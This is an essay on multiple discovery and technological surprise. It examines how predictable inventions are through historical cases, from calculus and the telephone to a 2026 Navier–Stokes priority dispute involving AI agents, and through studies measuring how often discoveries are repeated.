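# Multiple discovery and technological surprise: how far can inventions be predicted?

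## What do multiple discovery, technological surprise and predictability mean?

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. The telephone is the standard example. On February 14, 1876, the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell and, some hours later, a notice of the same basic idea from Elisha Gray (Hounshell, *Two Paths to the Telephone*, 1981). Sociologists have collected many such cases, which are usually taken to mean that inventions arrive once the groundwork for them is in place, more or less regardless of who makes them.

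Gene editing with CRISPR seems to suggest the opposite. CRISPR is a technique for altering DNA at a chosen spot, which biologists adapted from a microbial immune system. According to the geneticist Eric Lander, in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), thousands of laboratories adopted it within three years of the first reports that it worked in living eukaryotic cells (the kind that make up animals and plants), while the twenty years of research behind it remained little known. If groundwork leads to inventions, someone who follows the groundwork should be able to anticipate them, but few people outside a small field were following the research that led to CRISPR.

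How predictable inventions are matters most when the inventions are dangerous. One way to pose the problem is to imagine a guardian, an aligned AI (one that reliably pursues the aims people want it to pursue) that is far more capable than people and has the task of protecting humanity from catastrophe. It would have to deal with both existing weapons and those humans have yet to think of. Whether it could foresee the latter depends partly on what "foresee" means, and answering the question requires separating several ideas that writers on invention often treat as the same.

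### Multiples, singletons and ripeness

The sociologist Robert Merton named independent discoveries "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he used the term both for near-simultaneous discoveries and for cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery someone else made years earlier. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team has made.

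Merton did not accept singletons as evidence of individual genius, though they look like it. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, singletons need explaining. Part of the explanation, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that the people best able to repeat a discovery are also the most likely to hear of it, and once they have, they work on something else. Publication therefore turns would-be multiples into singletons. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many results unknown at his death, and other people did make those discoveries again. His case is good support for Merton, but the argument about publication also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always describe a singleton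 as a multiple that publication cut short.

It is also hard to decide when two people have found the same thing. Thomas Kuhn (1962) used the example of oxygen, which has at least three claimants, in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his book on scientific revolutions. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and thought it was nitrous oxide. A year later he took it for a purified form of common air. Antoine Lavoisier concluded by 1777 that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted. Kuhn argued that discovering something involves recognizing both that it exists and what it is, and that different people may do these at different times. Anyone who counts multiple discoveries has to choose how alike two findings must be, and a looser standard produces a higher count.

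An invention is ripe when the knowledge, tools and materials it needs already exist. Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century, was not ripe. Arthur C. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that Babbage had the principles right, but that engineering precise enough for his cogs and gears did not yet exist. Ripeness alone is not enough. Besides accumulated knowledge and tools, Merton listed a second condition, that a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. If they have not, a ripe invention may not appear for years. The lag is the time between an invention becoming possible and its first appearance.

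### Inevitable, replaceable, predictable

An invention is *inevitable* if someone would have made it sooner or later. It is *replaceable* if someone else would soon have made it without the actual inventor. It is *predictable* if an observer could have named it beforehand. People easily infer one of these from another, because an invention that was bound to come sounds like one that a clever person should have expected. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know them in advance.

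Calling a discovery inevitable is a weak claim because it leaves open when the discovery would happen. Clancy asks whether someone else would have found relativity if Einstein had died in childhood, and how quickly. Gregor Mendel worked out his laws of heredity by 1865, and three botanists arrived at them again in 1900, too late for anyone who had needed them in 1880.

The rediscovery rate measures replaceability as the chance per year that someone else independently makes a given discovery. If the rate is *r* and stays constant, the chance that someone makes the discovery within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over a decade, that is about 10% at a rate of 1% a year and 89% at 20% a year. Clancy notes that real rates may change, rising as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge or falling as they move on and forget the question.

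Neither inevitability nor replaceability makes a discovery predictable. The chemistry of the stars shows this for inevitability. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that people could never know what the heavenly bodies are made of. Over the next quarter-century, several physicists worked on spectrum analysis, which reveals a substance's composition from its light, and astronomers used the new instruments to study the sky. So many people were working on the technique that it is hard to imagine nobody ever using it to find out what stars are made of, yet Comte had considered that exact question and thought it unanswerable.

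One philosopher's mistake does not prove that nobody could have done better. X-rays are a stronger example, and their discoverer was also replaceable. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895 after noticing an unexpected glow on a screen some distance from his apparatus. Kuhn observed that experimenters all over Europe were using the same sort of equipment, so others must have been producing X-rays without knowing it. At least one had seen the glow without recognizing its importance. The physicist William Crookes, puzzled by fogged photographic plates, was also on the way to the discovery. If Röntgen had missed the glow, someone else would very probably have noticed it before long. But no physicist could have derived X-rays from the theories of the time, and Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists alive, at first called the news a hoax.

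How predictable X-rays were depended on what the observer knew, whereas their replaceability depended on how many laboratories had the equipment and how alert the people in them were. An observer with access to every laboratory's fogged plates and stray glows in 1894 might have suspected an unknown radiation, though no such observer existed. History could have shown Ogburn and Thomas at most that people had not known of inventions in advance, which is a weaker claim than theirs that inventions were unknowable in advance.

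### What a forecaster can name

Forecasts also differ in what they predict, which may be the kind of capability, the mechanism that will provide it, the date, the inventor or the consequences. Getting one of these right is little evidence of getting the others right.

Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, wrote of flying instruments in which a seated man would beat the air with artificial wings. He predicted the capability but not the mechanism, since aircraft do not flap their wings. Babbage foresaw the capability of the computer and much of its mechanism, but by Clarke's reckoning he was a hundred years early. Predicting the inventor can be just as hard. In 1875 it would have been sensible to expect the telephone to come from Gray, a professional with electrical patents, rather than from Bell, who taught elocution and, Hounshell says, had almost no mechanical skill. Gray, who had devised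 a telephone himself, watched Bell demonstrate one in June 1876 and judged that its commercial value would be limited, a poor forecast of consequences from someone so well placed to make one.

These differences matter to anyone preparing a defense. A defender who knows the capability knows what to protect against. Knowing the mechanism is more useful, because the defender can then watch or restrict the particular materials, machines or skills it requires. Knowing the date helps the defender decide how fast to work, and knowing the likely inventor narrows down where to look. A defender who predicts all of this correctly may still do nothing if they misjudge the consequences. A forecast that people will find new ways to harm one another is safe to make but too vague to help anyone prepare.

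### Technological surprise

A technological surprise is a capability, or a use of one, that the people responsible for preparing for it did not expect. At a 2009 symposium on the subject, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that "technology surprise" had no standard definition. Their 2026 report on the US Army's research, *Preventing Technology Surprise*, describes surprise in general as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. By either definition, whether a technology is a surprise depends on whose expectations are considered. The United States, for example, surprised the Soviet Union with stealth aircraft whose design drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev.

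The National Academies use the Defense Intelligence Agency's list of four types of technological surprise. The rarest is a major breakthrough in science or engineering, and their example is stealth aircraft. Another is secret progress, as when the British used an early computing device called the Bombe to help read messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machine without the Germans knowing. A third occurs when a rival moves faster than anyone expected, as Britain did with radar before the Battle of Britain. The fourth is a new use for familiar equipment, as when the German army massed its tanks in panzer divisions in 1940.

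Only the breakthrough involves a failure to foresee an invention. In the other three cases, a forecaster could have predicted the capability correctly and still been wrong about who had it, when it would be ready or how people would use it. The National Research Council, in *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), likewise wrote that some surprises arise in the laboratory and others in the later step from concept to fielded product, where speed alone can give one side a great advantage.

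A country can be surprised even by a weapon it has already built. During the Second World War the Germans tested a weapon much like chaff, the metallic material that aircraft release to confuse radar. They dropped the project for fear that the British would learn of it, but the British developed chaff anyway and used it against them. The naval strategist Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote, concluded that "important weapons that can be developed will in fact be developed", and by more than one side at once. This is too strong as a general law, since weapons that nobody developed leave little trace for historians to count. His advice to assume that the enemy knows as much as one's own side is sound, but it protects only against weapons that one's own side has thought of.

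Much of the difficulty in forecasting comes from dual-use research and technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In Ukraine, for example, soldiers have attached guns and explosives to commercially available drones. Someone who had accurately predicted cheap civilian drones would still have needed to consider how else people might use them.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a set of forecasts did. Precision is the share of forecast inventions that did appear. Recall is the share of the inventions that appeared which someone had forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 forecasts, each naming a different invention, and 10 of those inventions appear within the period. Suppose also that historians later count 40 important inventions in the same period. Then:

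- precision = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%
- recall = at most 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The second figure is a ceiling because some of the ten successes may be too minor to count among the forty. If only six of them count, recall is 15%. A reader who saw only the forecaster's list would think the record respectable, and could not tell that it missed thirty or more important inventions. Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires a separate list of the inventions that did appear. Somebody has to compile that list without looking at the forecasts, and people will disagree about which inventions were important enough to include.

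A forecaster can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. One who names 400 inventions and catches 36 of the 40 that appear has a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%. An investor would do badly with that list, because each wrong entry loses money. Someone guarding against danger should prefer it, because missing a danger does much more harm than preparing for one that never appears. The National Academies say that for the Army, a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one. Suppose the harm from meeting a danger unprepared is a thousand times the expense of preparing, and that preparation prevents the harm. Then preparing is worthwhile whenever the danger has more than one chance in a thousand of appearing, and someone who follows that rule will never use most of their preparations.

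Even so, forecasts need some precision. Anyone can achieve perfect recall by calling everything conceivable a threat, but then defenders can't use the warnings to decide where to put money or attention, and restrictions on dual-use research start to deprive people of its benefits. The National Academies recommend relying less on prediction and more on watching for early signs of an advance, which they compare to a smoke alarm. That makes the forecaster's job easier for dangers that take less than a month to counter, since a month's warning is enough, but someone still has to identify a danger ten years ahead if it takes ten years to counter.

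## What do the lists of simultaneous inventions show?

The best-known collection of multiples is the list of 148 that Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922. They gathered it mostly from histories of science, and it covers fields from astronomy to psychology as well as practical machines. Each entry gives a discovery, its claimants and, usually, their dates. The entry for sunspots, for instance, has Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner and Harriot, all in 1611. Most of the entries are scientific. The group of mechanical inventions at the end, which includes the sewing machine, the typewriter and the steamboat, has only 13 entries, though the telegraph and the telephone appear earlier.

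Ogburn's interest went beyond inventors. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he drew up a list of "great questions" early in his career, including whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces.

### Ability and the stock of culture

An invention needs able people and a stock of existing knowledge, tools and techniques, which Ogburn called culture. He thought that heredity gives each generation much the same spread of mental ability. Inventors come from the upper part of that spread, so ability matters, but if the spread stays the same, it cannot explain why one century produces many more inventions than the last. Culture does change, and this changes what people can invent. Nobody could build a wheeled machine before the wheel existed. Need alone achieves little, since people wanted to stop babies from dying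 long before they knew how. Once boats and steam engines existed, Ogburn thought it highly probable that someone would combine them.

Multiples are his most impressive evidence. If each invention depended on a rare mind, it would be odd for two such minds to produce the same thing within months of each other. If inventions depend on the stock of culture, this is unsurprising, because many able people have access to the same stock at once.

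Ogburn makes a good case against the idea that each invention depends on one particular genius, but he understates the role of ability. A larger population has more exceptionally able people even if the distribution of ability never changes, and populations grew along with the stock of culture. Ogburn mentioned this only in passing. He also compared the growth of culture to compound interest, because each invention adds to what later inventors can use. The number of US patents rose steeply, from 473 in 1840 to 39,882 in 1920, but Ogburn conceded that a straight line described the rise better than an upward curve. The figures therefore don't support his comparison, though patents are too crude a measure of invention to refute it.

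Ogburn had trouble explaining the wheel, which he thought people had very probably invented only once, although rolling logs and domesticated animals were not rare. He replied that the wheel must have required other conditions too, perhaps certain cutting tools, suitable ground or an urgent need, and that "chance" is a name for the conditions nobody has identified. He may have been right, but his explanation cannot be tested if he can add a condition whenever an invention fails to appear. He had the same problem explaining when inventions appeared. The airplane could not be built until there was a light, powerful engine, but Ogburn could not describe the other conditions fully enough to explain why it did not come ten years earlier.

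### Merton's stronger thesis

Ogburn had noticed that once an invention is widely known, no one has reason to invent it again. Merton built this into his much stronger hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples. Part of his evidence was that scientists keep early work secret, rush into print and quarrel about who was first, which would make little sense if they had no rivals. His rule of thumb was that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, it will probably describe a priority dispute a few pages later. One of his examples is the surgeon William Halsted, who Harvey Cushing wrote was indifferent to such matters. A book that quotes Cushing's remark also includes, some twenty pages later, a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated another surgeon's work on cocaine anesthesia by five or six years.

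The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. It is plausible for crowded fields, where a scientist who fears being beaten to a discovery usually has some reason to think that others are pursuing it, though they would not necessarily have made it. The behavior of anxious scientists in those fields is no evidence about a problem that only one person is working on.

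Merton believed that genius was real, but argued that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries. It would take many of them, each making some of the discoveries. A genius could therefore be replaceable in the long run and still make the discoveries much earlier than others would have. This position is more modest than Merton's slogan about multiples suggests, since a world without Newton might have had all of Newton's results, but later and from a dozen people.

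He also pointed out that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many people who had noticed that two or three people often make the same discovery independently. This is weak support for the theory, because many of them could have got the idea from one another, directly or through other writers.

### Successes without a denominator

A list of 148 multiples is not enough to work out how common multiples are, because that also depends on how many discoveries the histories behind the list described. If they described 300, about half were multiples, but if they described 3,000, only about 5% were. The list probably also overrepresents discoveries that people fought over, because a priority dispute leaves letters, lawsuits and pamphlets for historians to find.

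Ogburn saw that someone could draw up a striking list of inventions made only once. He answered that it would mean little, since nobody has reason to repeat a well-known invention. That is fair, but if publication explains why a discovery had no second discoverer, the discovery is not evidence for or against inevitability. Discoveries made only once, which may be most of the history of science, therefore can't help either side of the argument.

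The lists also omit failed attempts, as Merton acknowledged. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He wrote that discovery is therefore inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", one of which is how many competent people are trying. Merton warned that if research funders tried to avoid "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one team per problem, they might also prevent the problem from being solved. For basic problems, he thought it sensible to fund several attempts, much as an engineer builds in spare parts.

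Lists of simultaneous inventions show that many discoveries, including important ones, did not depend on the person who usually gets the credit. They can't be used to estimate how often discoveries are made more than once, because that requires a sample chosen without regard to whether someone repeated the discovery.

### One name, several things

The list's compilers noted that their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution is often more complete than another's. They left out the circulation of the blood because what Andrea Cesalpino wrote in 1571 differed too much from what William Harvey said in 1616. Other entries seem to warrant exclusion for the same reason. The entry for the flying machine names both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, whose unmanned models flew but whose full-sized machine did not. For the incandescent light, the list gives two claimants, from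 1838 and 1846, but not Thomas Edison or Joseph Swan. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, uses Edison and Swan as his example because both patented incandescent bulbs in 1880. Who counts as a simultaneous inventor of the lamp depends on whether the historian requires it to be practical.

Some discoveries listed as simultaneous were also made very far apart. The lists credit a theorem about hexagons to Pascal in 1639 and Bessel in 1820, and the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. Merton explained that a discovery can get lost in the noise of scientific communication, as Mendel's did, so that somebody has to make it again. But a gap of a century or more is poor evidence that inventions appear promptly once they are ripe.

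In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries in the lists name a class of inventions rather than a single invention that several people made. The historian Edward Constant examined the diversity of simultaneous inventions in 1978, with the steam turbine as one of his cases. In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval aimed jets of steam at a single wheel, which spun extremely fast and suited small machines such as cream separators. Charles Parsons let the steam expand gradually through many rows of blades, which worked well for power stations and ships. Both machines were steam turbines, but one could not simply have replaced the other.

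The economist Don Patinkin proposed in 1983 that an idea counts as a writer's discovery only if it was the "central message" of that writer's work. He used this test to deny that Michał Kalecki or the economists of the Stockholm School had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the test neglects what sociologists already knew about how knowledge develops. Patinkin's caution still has some merit. Economists routinely credit Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras with discovering marginal utility independently, but John Hicks remarked in 1934 that anyone who got to know their work would come to resent seeing them lumped together.

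How similar two discoveries must be to count as the same depends on the question. Patinkin wanted to know who had the theory, which requires a strict standard. A looser standard is enough for asking whether ships would have had turbines without Parsons, because another design that drove a ship well enough would have served instead. Schmookler's objection therefore weakens the claim that a particular machine was inevitable much more than the claim that some machine would soon have done the job. The second claim is also less informative, like Roger Bacon's forecast of flight.

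### How independent was the calculus?

Two people can make the same discovery because they learned from the same predecessors, or because one learned it from the other. Only the second explanation is a problem for Ogburn's theory that shared predecessors produce multiple discoveries. Stevin, for example, had read Archimedes. It can take a lot of evidence to tell which explanation is right, as it did for the invention of calculus.

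Isaac Newton worked out his method of calculus in 1665 and 1666. He let a few people see a short manuscript, *De analysi*, in 1669 and wrote a full treatise in 1671, but published neither at the time. Gottfried Leibniz took up advanced mathematics in Paris in 1672, had developed his own method and its signs, d and ∫, by late 1675, and published in 1684. Newton first published a full account in 1704.

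Newton thought of curves as traced by quantities that flow through time, and he calculated their speeds, which he called fluxions. Leibniz worked with tiny differences between neighboring values. To find how steeply the curve *y* = *x*² rises, they would have reasoned as follows (the dots are a notation that Newton adopted later):

- **Newton:** in a very short moment *o*, *x* grows by *ẋo* and *y* by *ẏo*. So *y* + *ẏo* = (*x* + *ẋo*)², which simplifies to *ẏ* = 2*xẋ* + *ẋ*²*o*. Dropping the last term, because *o* is vanishingly small, leaves *ẏ*/*ẋ* = 2*x*.
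- **Leibniz:** *y* + *dy* = (*x* + *dx*)², so *dy* = 2*x dx* + (*dx*)². Dropping (*dx*)² leaves *dy*/*dx* = 2*x*.

Both also realized that finding the area under a curve reverses this operation, and their rules worked for curves in general. By any ordinary standard they made the same discovery, although they pictured it differently.

Newton and Leibniz drew on much of the same earlier work. Both had studied Descartes's geometry. Pierre de Fermat already had a method for finding tangents and maxima, and Bonaventura Cavalieri had found areas by treating them as made of infinitely thin slices. The 1922 list has separate entries for several of these earlier steps, including Cavalieri's method, which Gilles de Roberval also devised.

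Newton and Leibniz were also in contact. In 1676 Newton wrote Leibniz two letters, sent through the secretary of the Royal Society. He explained his work on infinite series but concealed the method of fluxions in an anagram that nobody could have decoded without already knowing the answer. Leibniz visited London that October, read Newton's *De analysi* and copied out passages on series. In 1677 he replied to Newton and openly described his own method.

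A Swiss mathematician suggested in 1699 that Leibniz had borrowed the calculus from Newton. In 1712 the Royal Society appointed a committee to examine the documents, and Newton himself wrote its report, which decided in his favour. Historians now accept that the two men made the discovery independently. The strongest evidence is Leibniz's private papers from 1675, which show him developing his method step by step about a year before he saw Newton's *De analysi* or received his letters. Without those papers, a sceptic could have used the letters and Leibniz's visit to London to make quite a good case that he had borrowed it.

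The dates also fit Merton's thesis. Newton developed his method about nine years before Leibniz developed his. If Newton had published it in 1669, Leibniz would presumably have read about the calculus instead of inventing it, and this famous multiple would count as a singleton.

### Bell, Gray and the liquid transmitter

Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once by giving each message its own musical pitch. Bell's application of February 14, 1876, titled "Improvement in Telegraphy", was mostly about this kind of telegraphy. It also claimed a way of sending vocal and other sounds by making an electric current rise and fall in the same pattern as the vibrations in the air. In Bell's main design, the voice moved a piece of metal near an electromagnet, which produced the current. In a short passage, he added that the current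 could also be controlled by varying the resistance of the circuit, for example by moving a wire in a liquid.

Gray's document was a caveat, a notice that an inventor was working on something and intended to patent it. It was about transmitting speech from the start. The speaker's voice would shake a diaphragm, moving an attached rod up and down in a liquid. This would change the electrical resistance, making the current vary in the same pattern as the voice.

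Neither man had yet transmitted an intelligible sentence. Bell first did so on March 10, three days after the Patent Office granted his patent, using a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat. This similarity is the main reason for suspecting him of copying. In 1886 the patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore that he had shown Bell the caveat and taken money from him. Bell denied it under oath, and Wilber had earlier sworn the opposite. Bell's accusers believe that he or his lawyers added the passage about liquids after learning what Gray had filed. His defenders reply that he soon gave up the liquid transmitter and went on to demonstrate telephones that used the electromagnetic design he had been testing since the summer of 1875.

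Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought Bell's company in a dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favor in 1879, according to the passage from Potter in (Roughly) Daily. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents in 1888. Neither outcome settles what Wilber did, and his testimony is weak evidence for either side because he swore to both versions.

The charge that Bell took a transmitter from Gray hardly affects whether Bell was replaceable, though. An inventor is replaceable if someone else with the same idea worked independently, and even if the charge is true, Gray thought of an electric speaking telephone without any help from Bell.

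### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The same issues came up in September 2026, with AI systems doing much of the work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included among its Millennium Prize Problems the question of whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. Two of the problem's four versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that blowup can occur with such a force. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of blowup, also with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

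Nobody disputes that the two teams had predecessors in common. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which differed radically from what most mathematicians were doing. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge worked on the problem for most of a year, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found their Euler proof on August 15. He knew of hardly anyone else pursuing the forced version, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at it in a few days. By his account, the pair put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. When he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions, he was told that it did not look up user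 data, but his question about training went unanswered, as Scientific American also reports. He said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and was not accusing anyone.

According to OpenAI, the effort began on September 1, after staff heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents, so some were working on the forced versions from the start. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The proof came on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem.

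Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree over credit. In Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster says OpenAI staff asked him that question at a meeting on September 6. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's own proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and he apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career. The conversations were private, so outsiders can't tell whose memory is more accurate.

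The mathematics gives some support to OpenAI's claim of independence. The two Euler results are different theorems, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Assigning agents to every version also explains how they could have reached the forced problem without a hint. Possible influence through the training data is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's announcement says it is unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that the company cannot rule it out. In a later statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months would include the breakthrough of August 15 but not the earlier drafts, in which the pair were working through the literature and improving on preliminary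 results.

Even if no data leaked, the timing was not independent. OpenAI's staff tried the problem that week because they had heard that someone else had solved it. The rumor was partly wrong, since the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes, but it prompted a large search. The rumor largely explains why the two proofs came within days of each other, so their closeness is weaker evidence than usual that the problem was ripe. Better evidence is that a general search by AI agents succeeded within a week of starting. Historians rarely know about such rumors, so similar ones may explain the timing of some older near-simultaneous discoveries.

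The evidence that would settle the question about data probably exists. According to TNW, the missing details are which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on data from them, and what the logs of its agents' work contain. In the calculus dispute, the corresponding evidence was in Leibniz's private papers, which scholars did not study closely until the nineteenth century, long after he and Newton had died.

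## How often is a discovery made more than once?

Since the 1960s, researchers have counted multiple discoveries in samples that weren't selected for containing them, using scientists' careers, protein structures, technical vocabulary, citations and patents. In ordinary research, they mostly found multiples in about 5% of cases or fewer. Among famous inventions, the share is 38% or 55%, depending on whether failed attempts and mere descriptions count.

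### Scientists who lost the race

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. *Competition in Science* (1974), his article on the results, reports that more than 60% said another scientist had at least once published a discovery before they could. Clancy, who also reviews most of the later studies, gives the exact figure as 63% in a survey of 1,947 people, with 16% saying it had happened more than once.

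A career contains many projects, so this does not mean that most discoveries are multiples. Hagstrom also asked about current work, and 1.2% of the scientists said they had already been beaten to it. Clancy reasons that if the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two answers are compatible, because a scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being beaten on at least one. Both answers depend on scientists' own judgment of whether a rival's paper contained their discovery, though, and someone who has just been beaten may see a closer resemblance than an outsider would.

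Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, so it is unusually easy to tell whether they found the same thing. Journals require each team to deposit its structure in the archive, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If team A's structure became public after team B had deposited its own but before B's became public, Hill and Stein counted B as scooped, since B must have finished the work without seeing A's result.

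In one such race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University worked on the same complex of two proteins. They deposited their structures a week apart in the spring of 2013. Irvine's came out in June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's came out in August with a paper in a less prominent journal. The Leiden team wrote that the rival structure had the two proteins in an "essentially identical" arrangement.

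Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, just under 5% were in a race of this kind, and about 2.9% lost one. The 2.9% is close to Hagstrom's figure, although the method was completely different. It is a minimum, because many teams lose before they deposit a structure. Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, compared with 979 teams with comparable records that had already deposited theirs. Even this count omits teams that gave up before depositing anything, because they left no record.

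The researchers also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the risk of losing a very promising project to a rival between submission and publication. The average guess was 27%, more than three times the actual rate of 8% for comparable projects in the archive. Merton had treated scientists' anxiety about rivals as evidence that the rivals existed. They do exist, but scientists in this field overestimate the risk.

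### New words, shared citations and patents

Most sciences have no archive like this one, so researchers have looked for other signs that two papers contain the same idea. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for new technical words. They built a dictionary of those used in the field from 1991 to 2006, then searched the next five years of papers for words that weren't in it. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new words reappeared in at least one later year, and 197 of these (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers shared an author, so he thinks the true figure is closer to 2–3%.

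Painter and colleagues examined five words that several papers introduced at the same time and that appeared every year afterward: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". After checking for shared authors and citations between the papers, they judged 19 of the 22 papers independent. But a new word is a poor measure of a discovery. The five papers that introduced "triglyceride" included one on rat lungs and another on metabolic disease in Samoans. They shared a familiar medical term that had not yet appeared in this collection of papers.

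Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, looked for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing side by side, probably because they regard the two as one discovery. As he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, this produced 10,927 pairs, which he scored on how similar their texts were, how close together they appeared and whether a journal had printed them back to back. The papers in these pairs make up less than 0.08% of the database he searched, which holds 29.3 million biomedical papers. That percentage is a poor measure of how common multiple discoveries are, because the method can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the papers citing them are available in full. Bikard built the collection to compare what happens to twin ideas, and it is better suited to that.

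Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else filed first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy found 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 and about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years, a rate of 0.02%. The true rate of independent invention must be higher, because an inventor who finds a rival's patent and drops the idea never reaches an interference.

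Clancy made a second estimate from rejected applications. Over roughly a decade, patent examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many applicants then narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. He calculated that at most 57% of these rejections prevented a patent, so later applicants had reinvented at most 8% of the patents in the sample, or about 0.8% a year. Even this is a doubtful measure of independent invention. When the Patent Office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%, so secrecy evidently did not cause most of the overlap.

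Some parallel inventions may come from conversation. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied the engineers who set radio standards for mobile phones, using detailed attendance lists from their meetings. Firms received the same documents after each meeting, and this alone made their later patents more alike. When the inventors had attended the same meeting, the chance that two firms' patents would be similar was up to about five times higher, though still only 2.3%. People who attend the same meeting probably already have similar interests, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a count of similar patents will include some inventions that neither inventor would have made without meeting the other.

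### Famous inventions

Brian Potter got a very different result in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked up whether anybody else had tried to make each one. He found other attempts at 105 of them (55%). More than one inventor had succeeded or come close in 72 cases (38%).

The larger number includes cases where someone only described an invention, provided that the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs tried to patent its own. He probably never built one, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. The larger number also includes serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on making ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts,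 the approach with which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded. The 72 are cases like the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain ran in 1938 and Frank Whittle, by Potter's dates, in 1939. Potter left out imitators where he could identify them, such as Thomas Hancock, who began work on vulcanized rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

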